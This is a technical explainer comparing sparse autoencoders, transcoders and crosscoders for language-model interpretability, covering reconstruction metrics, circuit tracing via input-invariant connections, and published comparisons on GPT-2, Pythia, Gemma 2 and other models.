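# Which metrics should decide between sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders for circuit tracing, feature discovery and model diffing

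## The three kinds of dictionary and the three uses

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal computations. Each tool is a simple network that rewrites the long lists of numbers a language model computes internally as sums of a few reusable parts, in the hope that a person can understand the parts one at a time. All three are called *dictionaries* because the parts for every list come from one fixed set of entries.

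Researchers use dictionaries for three main purposes. In circuit tracing, they follow how one step of a computation leads to the next. In feature discovery, they look for the concepts that a network represents. In model diffing, they compare two models, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version, to find what the extra training changed. Papers that compare dictionaries report many different scores, which do not always rank the dictionaries in the same order. The choice should rest on a score that suits what each dictionary is trained to do and what the user wants to claim about the features it finds.

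### Activations, MLP layers and superposition

A language model of the transformer type turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and then changes that vector layer by layer. The vectors that arise along the way are *activations*. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and applies a nonlinear function. Both add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, lightly simplified:

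$$x_{mid} = x_{pre} + \mathrm{attention}(x_{pre}), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

The running sum, called the *residual stream*, holds everything earlier sublayers have added, whereas an MLP output holds only what one sublayer adds. This difference causes much of the difficulty in comparing dictionaries.

Single neurons are poor units of explanation, since many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that carry them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first is on, and a negative $h$ means that the second is on. This fails only when both are on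 and cancel out. If each is on independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, or once in 10,000 tokens when $p$ is 1%. Sharing therefore causes few errors as long as features are rare, which is why dictionaries have many more entries than the activation has dimensions and use only a few of them at a time.

### Four dictionaries on one scheme

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that all the common designs fit a single optimisation problem. An encoder turns an input vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. A decoder turns that list into a reconstruction of a target vector. Training reduces the squared distance between the reconstruction and the target while keeping the list sparse. One entry of the list, together with its weights, is a *latent*. Its encoder weights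 set how strongly it fires, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call a latent a feature, but it helps to keep the terms separate because it is often disputed whether a given latent matches any feature of the network.

In a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the encoder reads an activation and the decoder reconstructs that same activation. An SAE can be applied to the residual stream, an MLP's input or an MLP's output, and readers can't tell which from the name alone.

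A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that it differs from an SAE only in the training objective, but that makes their tasks quite different, even when both reconstruct the same MLP output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that the SAE is given that output and only has to find a sparse code for it, while the transcoder has to learn the nonlinear function that computes it from the MLP's input.

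Each latent in a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The rebuilt output at layer 5 is therefore a sum of contributions from latents at layers 1 to 5. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses this design. Designs with a separate transcoder for each layer are called *per-layer transcoders*.

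A *crosscoder* reconstructs several activations at once, which may come from many layers of one model or from the same layer of two models. Each latent fires with the same strength for all of them but has a separate decoder direction for each. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they present as a preliminary research note.

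In the formulas below, $z$ holds the latents' activations, $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, $\ell$ indexes the layers, and $s$ indexes the layers or models a crosscoder covers.

| Dictionary | Input | Target | Latents and reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | an activation $x$ | the same $x$ | $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc})$; $\hat{x}=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$ | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$ |
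| Transcoder | MLP input $x$ | MLP output $y=\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ | $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc})$; $\hat{y}=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$ | $\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$ |
| CLT | residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at each layer | MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ at each layer | $z^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc}x^{\ell})$; $\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{dec}z^{k}$ | $\sum_{\ell}\lVert y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh(c\,\lVert d^{\ell}_i\rVert z^{\ell}_i)$ |
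| Crosscoder | activations $a^{s}$ from all sources | the same $a^{s}$ | $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_s W^{s}_{enc}a^{s}+b_{enc})$; $\hat{a}^{s}=W^{s}_{dec}z+b^{s}_{dec}$ | $\sum_s\lVert a^{s}-\hat{a}^{s}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_s\lVert d^{s}_i\rVert$ |

For the CLT, $d^{\ell}_i$ joins all the decoder directions of one latent into a single vector, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh levels off, so a latent that fires very strongly is penalized only slightly more than one that fires moderately, and the penalty comes close to counting active latents. The choice of activation function is largely a matter of preference, and any of the following can be used with any target. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. BatchTopK applies that selection across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

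The crosscoder's penalty is less neutral, because it weights each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder directions. A latent whose direction has length 1 in a single model adds 1 to the penalty per unit of activation, and a latent with length 1 in both of two models adds 2. Treating the two directions as one long vector would reduce the 2 to about 1.41. Lindsey and colleagues use the sum, but they report that the single-vector alternative gives the better trade-off between error and total sparsity, and they recommend it where layer-specific or model-specific latents do not matter. The sum suits a search for latents that belong to one model only, because it gives no discount for a direction in the second model, but it also encourages such latents to form during training.

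Lindsey and colleagues regard SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder. A crosscoder with one source is an SAE, and one that reads only the MLP's input and reconstructs only its output is a transcoder. In their basic "acausal" crosscoder, a latent's activation can depend on layer 15 and still help reconstruct layer 3, so the latent cannot represent a step the network takes at layer 3. Circuit work therefore uses causal variants such as the CLT, in which each latent reads at one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones.

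### L0, FVU and loss increase

*L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a person has fewer parts to read, but the number depends on what counts as one part. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, three features persist through several layers of a network. Separate SAEs for each layer use 13 latents to represent them, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. When they counted active latents across a whole 18-layer model, the crosscoder had much lower error at a given L0. Their training loss penalises something closer to pairs of latent and layer. By that measure, the crosscoder still did better with the same total number of latents, but at large budgets it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders with a method that splits up the network's weights. It gives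 results under three definitions of sparsity and warns that an "active element" differs in structure between methods.

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the variance of the target. For a target $y$ with mean $\bar{y}$, the formula that Delisle and Tan (2026) use in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* becomes

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

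A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0. A dictionary that returned the mean for every token would score 1, and a worse one can score above 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports an FVU above 1 when a pruned MLP with no trained correction replaced the original in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. Other papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the example of 0.8046, which means the crosscoder preserves 80.46% of the variance.

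*Loss increase* measures how substituting the dictionary's output affects the model's predictions. Dunefsky and colleagues record the original model's next-token loss on a large body of text, then run the model again with the dictionary's output in place of the MLP's and subtract the first loss from the second. Delisle and Tan do the same with an SAE's reconstruction and call the result the splice cost.

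Some papers turn the loss into a percentage, "loss recovered", by comparing it with the loss after deleting the component. The percentage depends on how the component is deleted. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.1 with the dictionary in place. If replacing the component with its average output gives a loss of 3.5, the dictionary recovers 80%. If replacing it with zeros gives 5.0, the same dictionary recovers 95%. Shi and colleagues find both conventions in use and warn against comparing percentages between them.

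A low FVU does not guarantee a small loss increase. Squared error weighs each direction by its variance, but the network may make little use of a direction in which activations vary a lot. Shi and colleagues cite a case from earlier work by Braun and others in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents around one high-variance direction, even though disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A dictionary whose training also took the model's output into account used two latents for it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also found a mismatch between the two kinds of score. Transcoders had a middling FVU among the replacements it tested, but they shifted the model's output probabilities substantially more than any of the trained replacements built from the MLP's own neurons.

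### Why errors on different targets cannot be compared

FVU values for different targets are not directly comparable, because FVU divides the error by the variance of the target. Suppose the residual stream after a certain layer has a variance of 100, and the MLP output that this layer added has a variance of 4.

| | SAE on the residual stream | Transcoder for the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of its target | 100 | 4 |
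| Mean squared error | 2 | 1 |
| FVU | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Error left in the residual stream when its output goes into the model | 2 | 1 |

The transcoder's FVU is more than twelve times worse than the SAE's. But when its output goes back into the model, the rest of the stream is unchanged, so the stream is off by 1, compared with 2 for the SAE. This smaller error doesn't make the transcoder the better dictionary, because only the SAE had to reconstruct the rest of the stream. The two FVUs measure error on different vectors, and there is no conversion factor between them.

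In the residual stream, a low FVU can also mostly reflect how well the SAE reconstructs a single easy direction. For example, if 90 of the 100 units of variance lie along one direction and the SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly, its total error of 2 falls on the other 10 units. The FVU is then 0.02 overall but 0.20 on those 10 units.

Real models are more lopsided than this. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction carries 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they examined. The cause is "massive activations", which are huge values in a few coordinates. If an SAE reconstructs this direction almost exactly, its reported FVU is roughly $(1-w_1)$ times its FVU on everything else, where $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant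 direction, so the reported FVU understates the rest of the error by a factor of about 890. These SAEs were modest, with 64 latents per token and training on activations from 5 million tokens, so the 33% doesn't show how well the best SAEs perform, but the formula holds for any SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction accurately. Reported FVUs are also hard to compare across models or layers because $w_1$ varies. It is 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B.

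Loss increase has the same unit everywhere, but its values still aren't directly comparable because each measures the damage from a different replacement. An SAE on the residual stream replaces the entire stream at one layer, a transcoder replaces one MLP, and a full set of cross-layer transcoders replaces every MLP at once.

SAEs and transcoders can be compared fairly only if they reconstruct the same target. *DifFRACT* (2026), which works on an image generator, trains SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures to reconstruct the same MLP output, then compares their errors at matched L0. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise has both reconstruct MLP outputs before comparing FVU. However, this restricts the SAE to the MLP output, and the SAE a researcher would choose for feature discovery may well be one trained on the residual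 stream.

### What each use claims

Even when the comparison is fair, reconstruction error and loss increase establish rather little about individual latents. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. A claim at the low end is that an activation contains some information about a feature. A higher one is that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour, which a small loss increase supports. The highest is that an account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Circuit tracing, feature discovery and model diffing need different claims, and different findings would refute those claims.

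**Circuit tracing** makes claims that some latents causally affect others. Dunefsky and colleagues describe its aim as finding the part of a model's computation responsible for most of a given behaviour. In one of their examples, a latent for Polish surnames feeds a later latent. An experiment on one text may show that the surname latent matters there, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the surname latent sometimes fires when the later one does not. A causal claim about one prompt fails if suppressing the earlier latent's direction in the original model on that prompt does not affect the later latent as predicted. If the claim is about the network in general, one class of inputs on which the connection breaks is enough to refute it. Transcoders are appealing partly because they separate a connection's fixed strength from its contribution on one input.

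For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back in and hold certain parts of the computation fixed, so that their substitute model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly. They compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere, and point out that it may still work by a different mechanism. Because matching outputs can't rule this out, the informative test is to perturb the original model along a latent's direction and see whether later latents and the output change as the circuit predicts. In their experiments, the results were generally consistent with the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Perturbing only the substitute would not test the circuit, because the circuit was derived from the substitute. Lindsey and colleagues raise a related concern about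 latents that span layers, which give a shorter causal account that probably differs from the underlying model's mechanism.

In feature discovery, researchers claim that a latent stands for one describable property. The claim fails if the latent fires where the property is absent or stays silent where it is present. Label scores, which measure how well a written description predicts a latent's firing, capture both failures to the extent that the test texts contain them.

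Low reconstruction error does not rule out either failure. Tang and colleagues prove that a dictionary with more latents than there are true features can reach zero error, in their simplified version of the loss, without recovering any of those features. They also show how training can stall at a bad solution. For example, suppose two features that never occur together point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has two latents. If the first latent fires for both features and writes (½, ½), and the second never fires, the dictionary reconstructs each feature as the average of the two, with an error of ½. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss. If the two features are equally common, describing the first latent as either one would be wrong half the time.

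Retraining provides another kind of counter-evidence. If a latent is a unit of the network, a second dictionary trained from a different random start should contain a similar one. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when each was removed, then looked for close matches to the top 50 in other runs. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. A latent's failure to recur is evidence against calling it a unit of the network, but its description may still be accurate, because it may still fire exactly where its label predicts. The result is specific to models with one overwhelmingly dominant direction. In Gemma-2-9B, which lacks one, 92% of the top latents recurred.

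**In model diffing, the claim is that a latent belongs to one model and not the other.** Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. They compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder directions, which later work turned into the relative decoder norm, and found three clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own. Most of these had no immediately apparent meaning, but that isn't evidence for or against their being exclusive, because training could well create a difference that is hard to describe, and a latent with an obvious meaning might be present in both models.

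The claim that a latent is exclusive to one model is fragile because it is partly a claim that the feature is absent from the other. If the latent's decoder direction for the base model has length zero, the crosscoder does not use the latent to reconstruct the base model's activations. The base model could still have the feature, but other latents may cover it, or it may be too weak to justify the extra penalty. To refute exclusivity, one would need to show that the base model's activations contain the latent's direction on the tokens where it fires, and that adding the latent would explain part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues report that later work traced some apparently exclusive latents to the training objective, though without an estimate of how many.

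An SAE can also be used for diffing, but it supports a different claim. If a latent from an SAE trained on the base model fires in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model on the same prompt, the fine-tuned model is using a concept from the base model in a new context. This is a real change between the models, but it doesn't involve a latent exclusive to either one.

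## Transcoders and sparse autoencoders on one MLP layer

An SAE and a transcoder can both reconstruct the output of the same MLP, so comparing them on a single MLP is fair. Dunefsky and colleagues claimed that transcoders are about as accurate and readable as SAEs in this setting, and that they also let researchers trace a computation through the MLP in a way that holds for every input. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found transcoders less accurate than SAEs in a newer model. If that ranking is right, researchers who want to trace circuits in such a model have to decide how much accuracy they would give up to do so with a transcoder.

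### How one transcoder latent affects a later one

Consider a latent in a later transcoder, with encoder direction $e'$ and bias $b'$. It reads the residual stream at one token, just before its own MLP, and fires with strength

$$z' = \mathrm{ReLU}(e' \cdot x'_{mid} + b')$$

Because the stream is a running sum, its dot product with $e'$ splits into one term for each part, and an earlier MLP with input $x_{mid}$ contributes exactly $e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_{mid})$. Dunefsky and colleagues now put the transcoder in place of that earlier MLP. Its output is a sum of decoder directions $d_i$, each multiplied by an activation $z_i$, plus a constant:

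$$e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_{mid}) \approx \sum_i z_i(x_{mid})\,(d_i \cdot e') + e' \cdot b_{dec}$$

The contribution of latent $i$ is therefore $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e')$. The activation $z_i$ changes from token to token, but the dot product $d_i \cdot e'$ contains only trained weights, so it is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues call it *input-invariant* for this reason.

For example, suppose the earlier latent's decoder direction is (1, 0) and the later latent's encoder direction is (0.5, 2). Their dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 0.5. With this same connection of 0.5, the earlier latent adds 2 to the later latent's input on a token where it fires at 4, and adds 4 on a token where it fires at 8.

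Researchers can repeat this step because a transcoder latent's encoder reads the MLP's input and its decoder writes to the MLP's output. Once a researcher knows that latent $i$ mattered, dot products with its encoder show which earlier latents drove it. Dunefsky and colleagues automate this for a single prompt. Their search ranks all earlier latents and attention heads by contribution, keeps the strongest few, and extends each path backwards for a set number of steps. Dot products between a latent's encoder and the token embeddings give another constant, the direct effect of each token in the vocabulary on that latent.

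To test how informative these constants are, they tried to work out what randomly chosen latents in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any of the text. In the case they describe most fully, the target latent received input from three latents tied to semicolons, years such as 1973 and 1967, and an opening parenthesis, respectively. It also received input from a layer-6 latent whose strongest constant connections ran back to one latent for Eastern European surnames and another for English surnames. They guessed that the target latent fires on semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

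### Why the path through an SAE does not split

Like a transcoder, an SAE trained on the MLP's output has a fixed connection to later latents, because it also adds a sum of decoder directions to the residual stream. Tracing what made an SAE latent fire is harder. Its encoder reads the MLP's output, so any path from a latent before the MLP passes through the original MLP's nonlinear neurons.

Suppose an SAE latent before the MLP has decoder direction $d$ and fires at $z$, and an SAE latent after the MLP has encoder direction $e'$. A standard estimate of the effect multiplies the activation by a gradient:

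$$z \; e'^{\top} J(x)\, d$$

$J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's output with respect to its input. Unlike in a linear layer, this matrix changes with $x$, because each neuron's slope depends on its total input, including the contributions of all the other latents.

For example, suppose a toy MLP has two ReLU neurons and takes a pair of numbers as input. The earlier latent adds its activation to the first number, and the rest of the text determines the second. Neuron A takes the first number as input, and neuron B takes the sum of both. Each unit of A's activation adds 0.5 to the later latent's input, and each unit of B's adds 1. The earlier latent has an activation of 4 in every row below.

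| Second number, set by the rest of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Slope from earlier to later latent | Activation × slope | Change if the earlier latent goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| −2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| −10 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The earlier latent has the same activation on every text, but its connection to the later one is 1.5 on some texts and 0.5 on others, so an average such as 1.2 would match none of them. In the middle row, the gradient is also inaccurate for the text it was computed on, because neuron B switches off halfway as the latent's activation falls. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an SAE latent is usually a dense combination of them, so many neurons would need checking.

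A transcoder moves this dependence on context from the strengths of the connections to the list of active latents, which sparsity keeps short enough to read. Suppose a transcoder for the toy MLP learned two latents that copy neurons A and B. On every text, the earlier latent would have a connection of 1 to each copy, and the copies of A and B would have connections of 0.5 and 1 to the later latent. The text would determine only whether B fires.

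### What the formula leaves out

The approximation in the derivation leaves out the transcoder's error. If the real MLP adds 6.5 to the later latent's input and the transcoder's latents account for 5, the remaining 1.5 belongs to no latent. A graph can include it as an error node, but that node has no description and nothing upstream to trace. Every step after the approximation sign is exact, so the doubtful step is the one inside the latent, from encoder to decoder. The formula assumes that when the input matches a latent's encoder, the real MLP writes that latent's decoder direction.

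The formula also leaves out firing thresholds, because it gives the contribution to the later latent's input before the bias and the ReLU. Suppose the later latent in the first example has a bias of −3 and receives no other input. Contributions of 2 and 4 then produce activations of 0 and 1, so doubling the earlier activation makes the later latent fire. The fixed connection of 0.5 determines how much a given activation of the earlier latent adds to the later one's input, but whether the later latent fires also depends on its bias and other inputs.

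A latent on an earlier token can affect a latent on a later token only through attention heads, so its contribution is also multiplied by the head's attention score, which measures how strongly the later token draws on the earlier one. For example, an activation of 8, a connection of 0.5 through the head's weights and an attention score of 0.25 give a contribution of 1. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the score as fixed for a given text, so their method can show that a year two tokens earlier mattered, but not why the head attended to that token.

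Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each sublayer, is a smaller complication. The scale varies by token, and Dunefsky and colleagues estimate it on each input and multiply the effects by it. All direct paths into one later latent on one token share the same scale, so it changes the sizes of the earlier latents' effects but not their order.

Because of these omissions, input-invariance holds, up to that scale, only for direct connections on one token and for the part of an attention path that runs through fixed weights. *DifFRACT* similarly splits contributions in an image generator into an activation and what it calls a virtual weight. That weight contains a gradient through the attention pattern of one image at one generation step, so it is not a constant of the network.

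### The comparison on GPT-2 small and Pythia

Transcoders would be of little use for tracing if they were much worse than SAEs at replacing the MLP. To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Both kinds of dictionary were trained to reproduce the MLP's output. All had 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and all used the same random seed and 60 million tokens of web text. For each model, they trained several dictionaries of each kind with different sparsity penalties, then measured L0 and the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens.

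At a given L0, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. This is surprising because the transcoder has the harder task. But Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and used it for both, because they lacked the computing power for a second search. They acknowledge that other settings might have put SAEs ahead. The experiment is still good evidence that transcoders can be accurate, but it is weaker evidence that they are more accurate than SAEs.

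A person also judged 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random sparse autoencoder latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The rater saw the latents in shuffled order, each with the texts on which it fired most strongly, and didn't know which dictionary each latent came from.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
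| Interpretable, but tied to a token regardless of context | 6 of the 41 | 16 of the 38 |

The SAE in this table reconstructs the MLP's *input*, unlike the SAEs in the loss comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted both encoders to read the same space, since the encoder alone decides where a latent fires. The choice is reasonable, but no single SAE went through both tests, and the rating doesn't measure how readable an SAE on MLP outputs would be. The two dictionaries were otherwise well matched, with L0s of 44 and 48 and losses of 3.35 and 3.36.

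A difference of three interpretable latents in 50 is within chance, since the standard error of the difference is about four latents at this sample size. The gap in the last row is larger. Of the interpretable latents, 15% in the transcoder and 42% in the SAE responded to one or two particular tokens wherever they appeared. Such latents are easy to describe but add little to what the text already shows, so counting interpretable latents alone makes the SAE look better than it is here. Later studies replaced the human rater with automated label scores and covered far more latents.

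### The opposite ranking on Gemma 2

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's open release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer and sublayer of the 2B and 9B versions and includes one suite of transcoders for the 2B version's MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues found that these transcoders raised the model's loss more than their SAEs on MLP outputs did at the same L0. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same metric and also targeted the output of one MLP, so a difference in what was measured can't explain why the results are reversed.

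Model size is an unlikely explanation. Gemma 2 2B is less than twice as large as Pythia-1.4B, and in the earlier study transcoders compared more favourably with sparse autoencoders as models grew.

The type of MLP is a better candidate. In GPT-2 and Pythia, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of its inputs. Gemma 2 has *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. When both sums double, the neuron's output can quadruple, whereas a standard transcoder latent above its threshold only doubles. A transcoder therefore needs several latents with different thresholds to approximate one gated neuron closely. An SAE takes the MLP's output as its input, so it doesn't have to approximate the function that produced it. Gemma 2 also normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the stream,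 and Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs reconstruct the normalised vector. A transcoder with that target would have to approximate the normalisation too.

If gating is the cause, a different architecture might help. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), whose experiments include Gemma 2 2B, adds a linear term $W_{skip}x$ to the transcoder's output and reports that this approximates the MLP better without lowering interpretability scores. The tracing calculation still works, because the linear term connects a direction $d$ in the MLP's input to a later encoder vector $e'$ with the fixed weight $e' \cdot W_{skip}d$. But this part of the effect doesn't pass through any latent, so describing latents will not explain it.

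The training recipe may matter as much as the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders with their SAE recipe, apart from two differences. They had tuned one sensitive setting, which controls how JumpReLU thresholds learn, by training SAEs at several layers and sites. Two other steps in the recipe make sense only when the input and target are the same vector. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and the decoder's bias is subtracted from the input. Even with such steps removed, the remaining settings may not suit a transcoder. If they don't, the comparison would favor SAEs, whereas the bias in Dunefsky and colleagues' study would favor transcoders, because its learning rate came from them.

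The two studies also differed in training method and amount of data. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU with a penalty on the size of activations, and trained their dictionaries on 60 million tokens. Gemma Scope used JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of activations, and trained even its smallest SAEs on 4 billion tokens. Either difference could help one kind of dictionary more than the other. Separating these causes would require tuning SAEs and transcoders independently, with the same budget, on a gated and an ungated MLP. Until then, the Gemma result shows only that transcoders can do worse than SAEs under a modern recipe.

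Google has since released transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters in Gemma Scope 2, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* analyses them. According to its subtitle, "many transcoder features are neurons in disguise". This matters for tracing because a neuron also writes one fixed direction, so its activation can be separated from its connection to a later latent, as with a transcoder latent, but with no approximation. Where a transcoder latent copies a neuron, a researcher could trace that step through the original MLP.

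### Comparisons with the same training for both

*DifFRACT* trains its matched SAEs and transcoders with the same setup, which removes the most obvious source of unfairness in comparing them. It studies FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes text and image in separate streams. For each stream, at an early, a middle and a late block, it trains three transcoders and three SAEs with increasing sparsity penalties, giving 36 dictionaries in total. In all six combinations of stream and block, transcoders had a similar or slightly lower error than SAEs at matched L0.

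Using the same training settings for both methods may favor one of them. The comparison also measures reconstruction error rather than the effect on the finished image, and results from an image generator may not apply to language models. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that predicting an MLP's output must be less accurate than reconstructing it.

*Sparse Transformer* tests whether an SAE or a transcoder finds the units that the MLP uses. Its test model is a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which exactly eight fire on any token, and each neuron writes a known direction. The paper trains an SAE and a transcoder on the third MLP, both with 8,192 latents and eight active, then finds the decoder direction closest to each neuron's direction by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

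The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also had the lower normalised reconstruction error, 0.010 against 0.038. It stayed ahead with four or 16 active latents and with a different sparsity rule, using three random seeds for each variant. An SAE could in principle have matched the neurons exactly, because every output was a sum of eight directions from a set of 8,192.

An SAE can reconstruct an MLP's output well and still misidentify the neurons that produced it. Suppose that on some tokens two neurons fire together and write (1, 0) and (0, 1), and on others a third neuron fires alone and writes (1, 1). The MLP's output is (1, 1) in both cases. An SAE receives only this output, so it must give both cases the same code, and the sparsest code is a single latent that writes (1, 1). The reconstruction is perfect, but on the first kind of token this latent matches the third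 neuron, which didn't fire. A transcoder receives the MLP's input instead, which may differ between the two cases.

The test model is small, however, and its MLP suits a transcoder unusually well because every neuron, like a transcoder latent, has one input direction, a threshold and one output direction. This match also holds in the variants with four or 16 active latents. A gated MLP doesn't match a transcoder this way, so the transcoder's large advantage in *Sparse Transformer* and its disadvantage in Gemma 2 could both be real.

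| Comparison | Model | Measure | Result at matched sparsity | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Loss increase | Transcoder equal or better | Learning rate chosen on transcoders |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, gated MLPs | Loss increase | SAE better | SAE recipe with two changes |
| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell], six settings | Normalised error | Transcoder equal or slightly better | Same for both |
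| *Sparse Transformer* | Five-layer model with sparse MLPs | Normalised error; match to known neurons | Transcoder better on both | Same for both |

### Circuits built from SAE latents

SAEs can also support circuits, so transcoders' advantage in tracing does not by itself decide between them. Samuel Marks and others built sparse feature circuits from SAE latents in 2024, before Dunefsky and colleagues published their method. Dunefsky and colleagues describe this line of work as a mix of causal interventions and gradient-based approximations to the MLP. In an intervention, a researcher changes one latent's activation and reruns the model to measure the effect. Doing that for every pair of latents would take far too many runs, so researchers use a gradient as a linear estimate of the effect, as in the fifth column of the toy table. Marks and others also kept error nodes in their graphs, and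 Dunefsky and colleagues adopted the idea for transcoders.

This approach has the advantage of keeping the original MLP in place, so the gradient describes the network's own computation at that input. Transcoder tracing instead needs a good imitation of every MLP it crosses. But the gradient's linear estimate can fail when neurons switch on or off, as in the middle row of the toy table, although a researcher can check the most important edges by actually intervening on them.

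The SAE circuit describes only the text it was traced on. A researcher who has traced the effect of a Polish surname in one text must repeat the analysis on texts with English surnames to learn whether those have the same effect. The transcoder's weights let the researcher rank all such alternatives at once, including ones nobody thought to test.

Lieberum and colleagues evidently saw uses for both SAEs and transcoders. They say they trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer partly so that Marks and others' approach could be scaled to larger models. But they also list as an open problem whether transcoders can be used to find input-independent circuits from the weights, even though they had measured a worse trade-off for transcoders.

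### Whether tracing should decide

A claim about one prompt doesn't need a fixed connection, so it can use either SAE latents with gradients or transcoder latents with dot products. The better choice is the one that more accurately predicts the effects of interventions on the original model. None of the four comparisons in the table measured this accuracy. A neater formula isn't enough reason to prefer a transcoder for a single prompt, particularly if it reconstructs less well.

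The SAE has no equivalent of the transcoder's constant connections for claims about how a connection behaves across inputs. Lower reconstruction error wouldn't change this, because even with a perfect SAE, the MLP's slopes between latents would still vary with the input. This is a good reason to prefer the transcoder even where its loss increase is somewhat higher. But the constant connections describe the transcoder, so if it approximates the MLP poorly, they don't accurately describe the MLP.

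It is hard to tell from the loss increase how much error in an MLP's output is too much. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that even relatively large errors in one MLP's output have a limited effect on the loss, because a single sublayer adds only a small part of the residual stream. The loss increase is also measured by replacing one MLP on average text, whereas a circuit may cross ten MLPs and concern one narrow behaviour.

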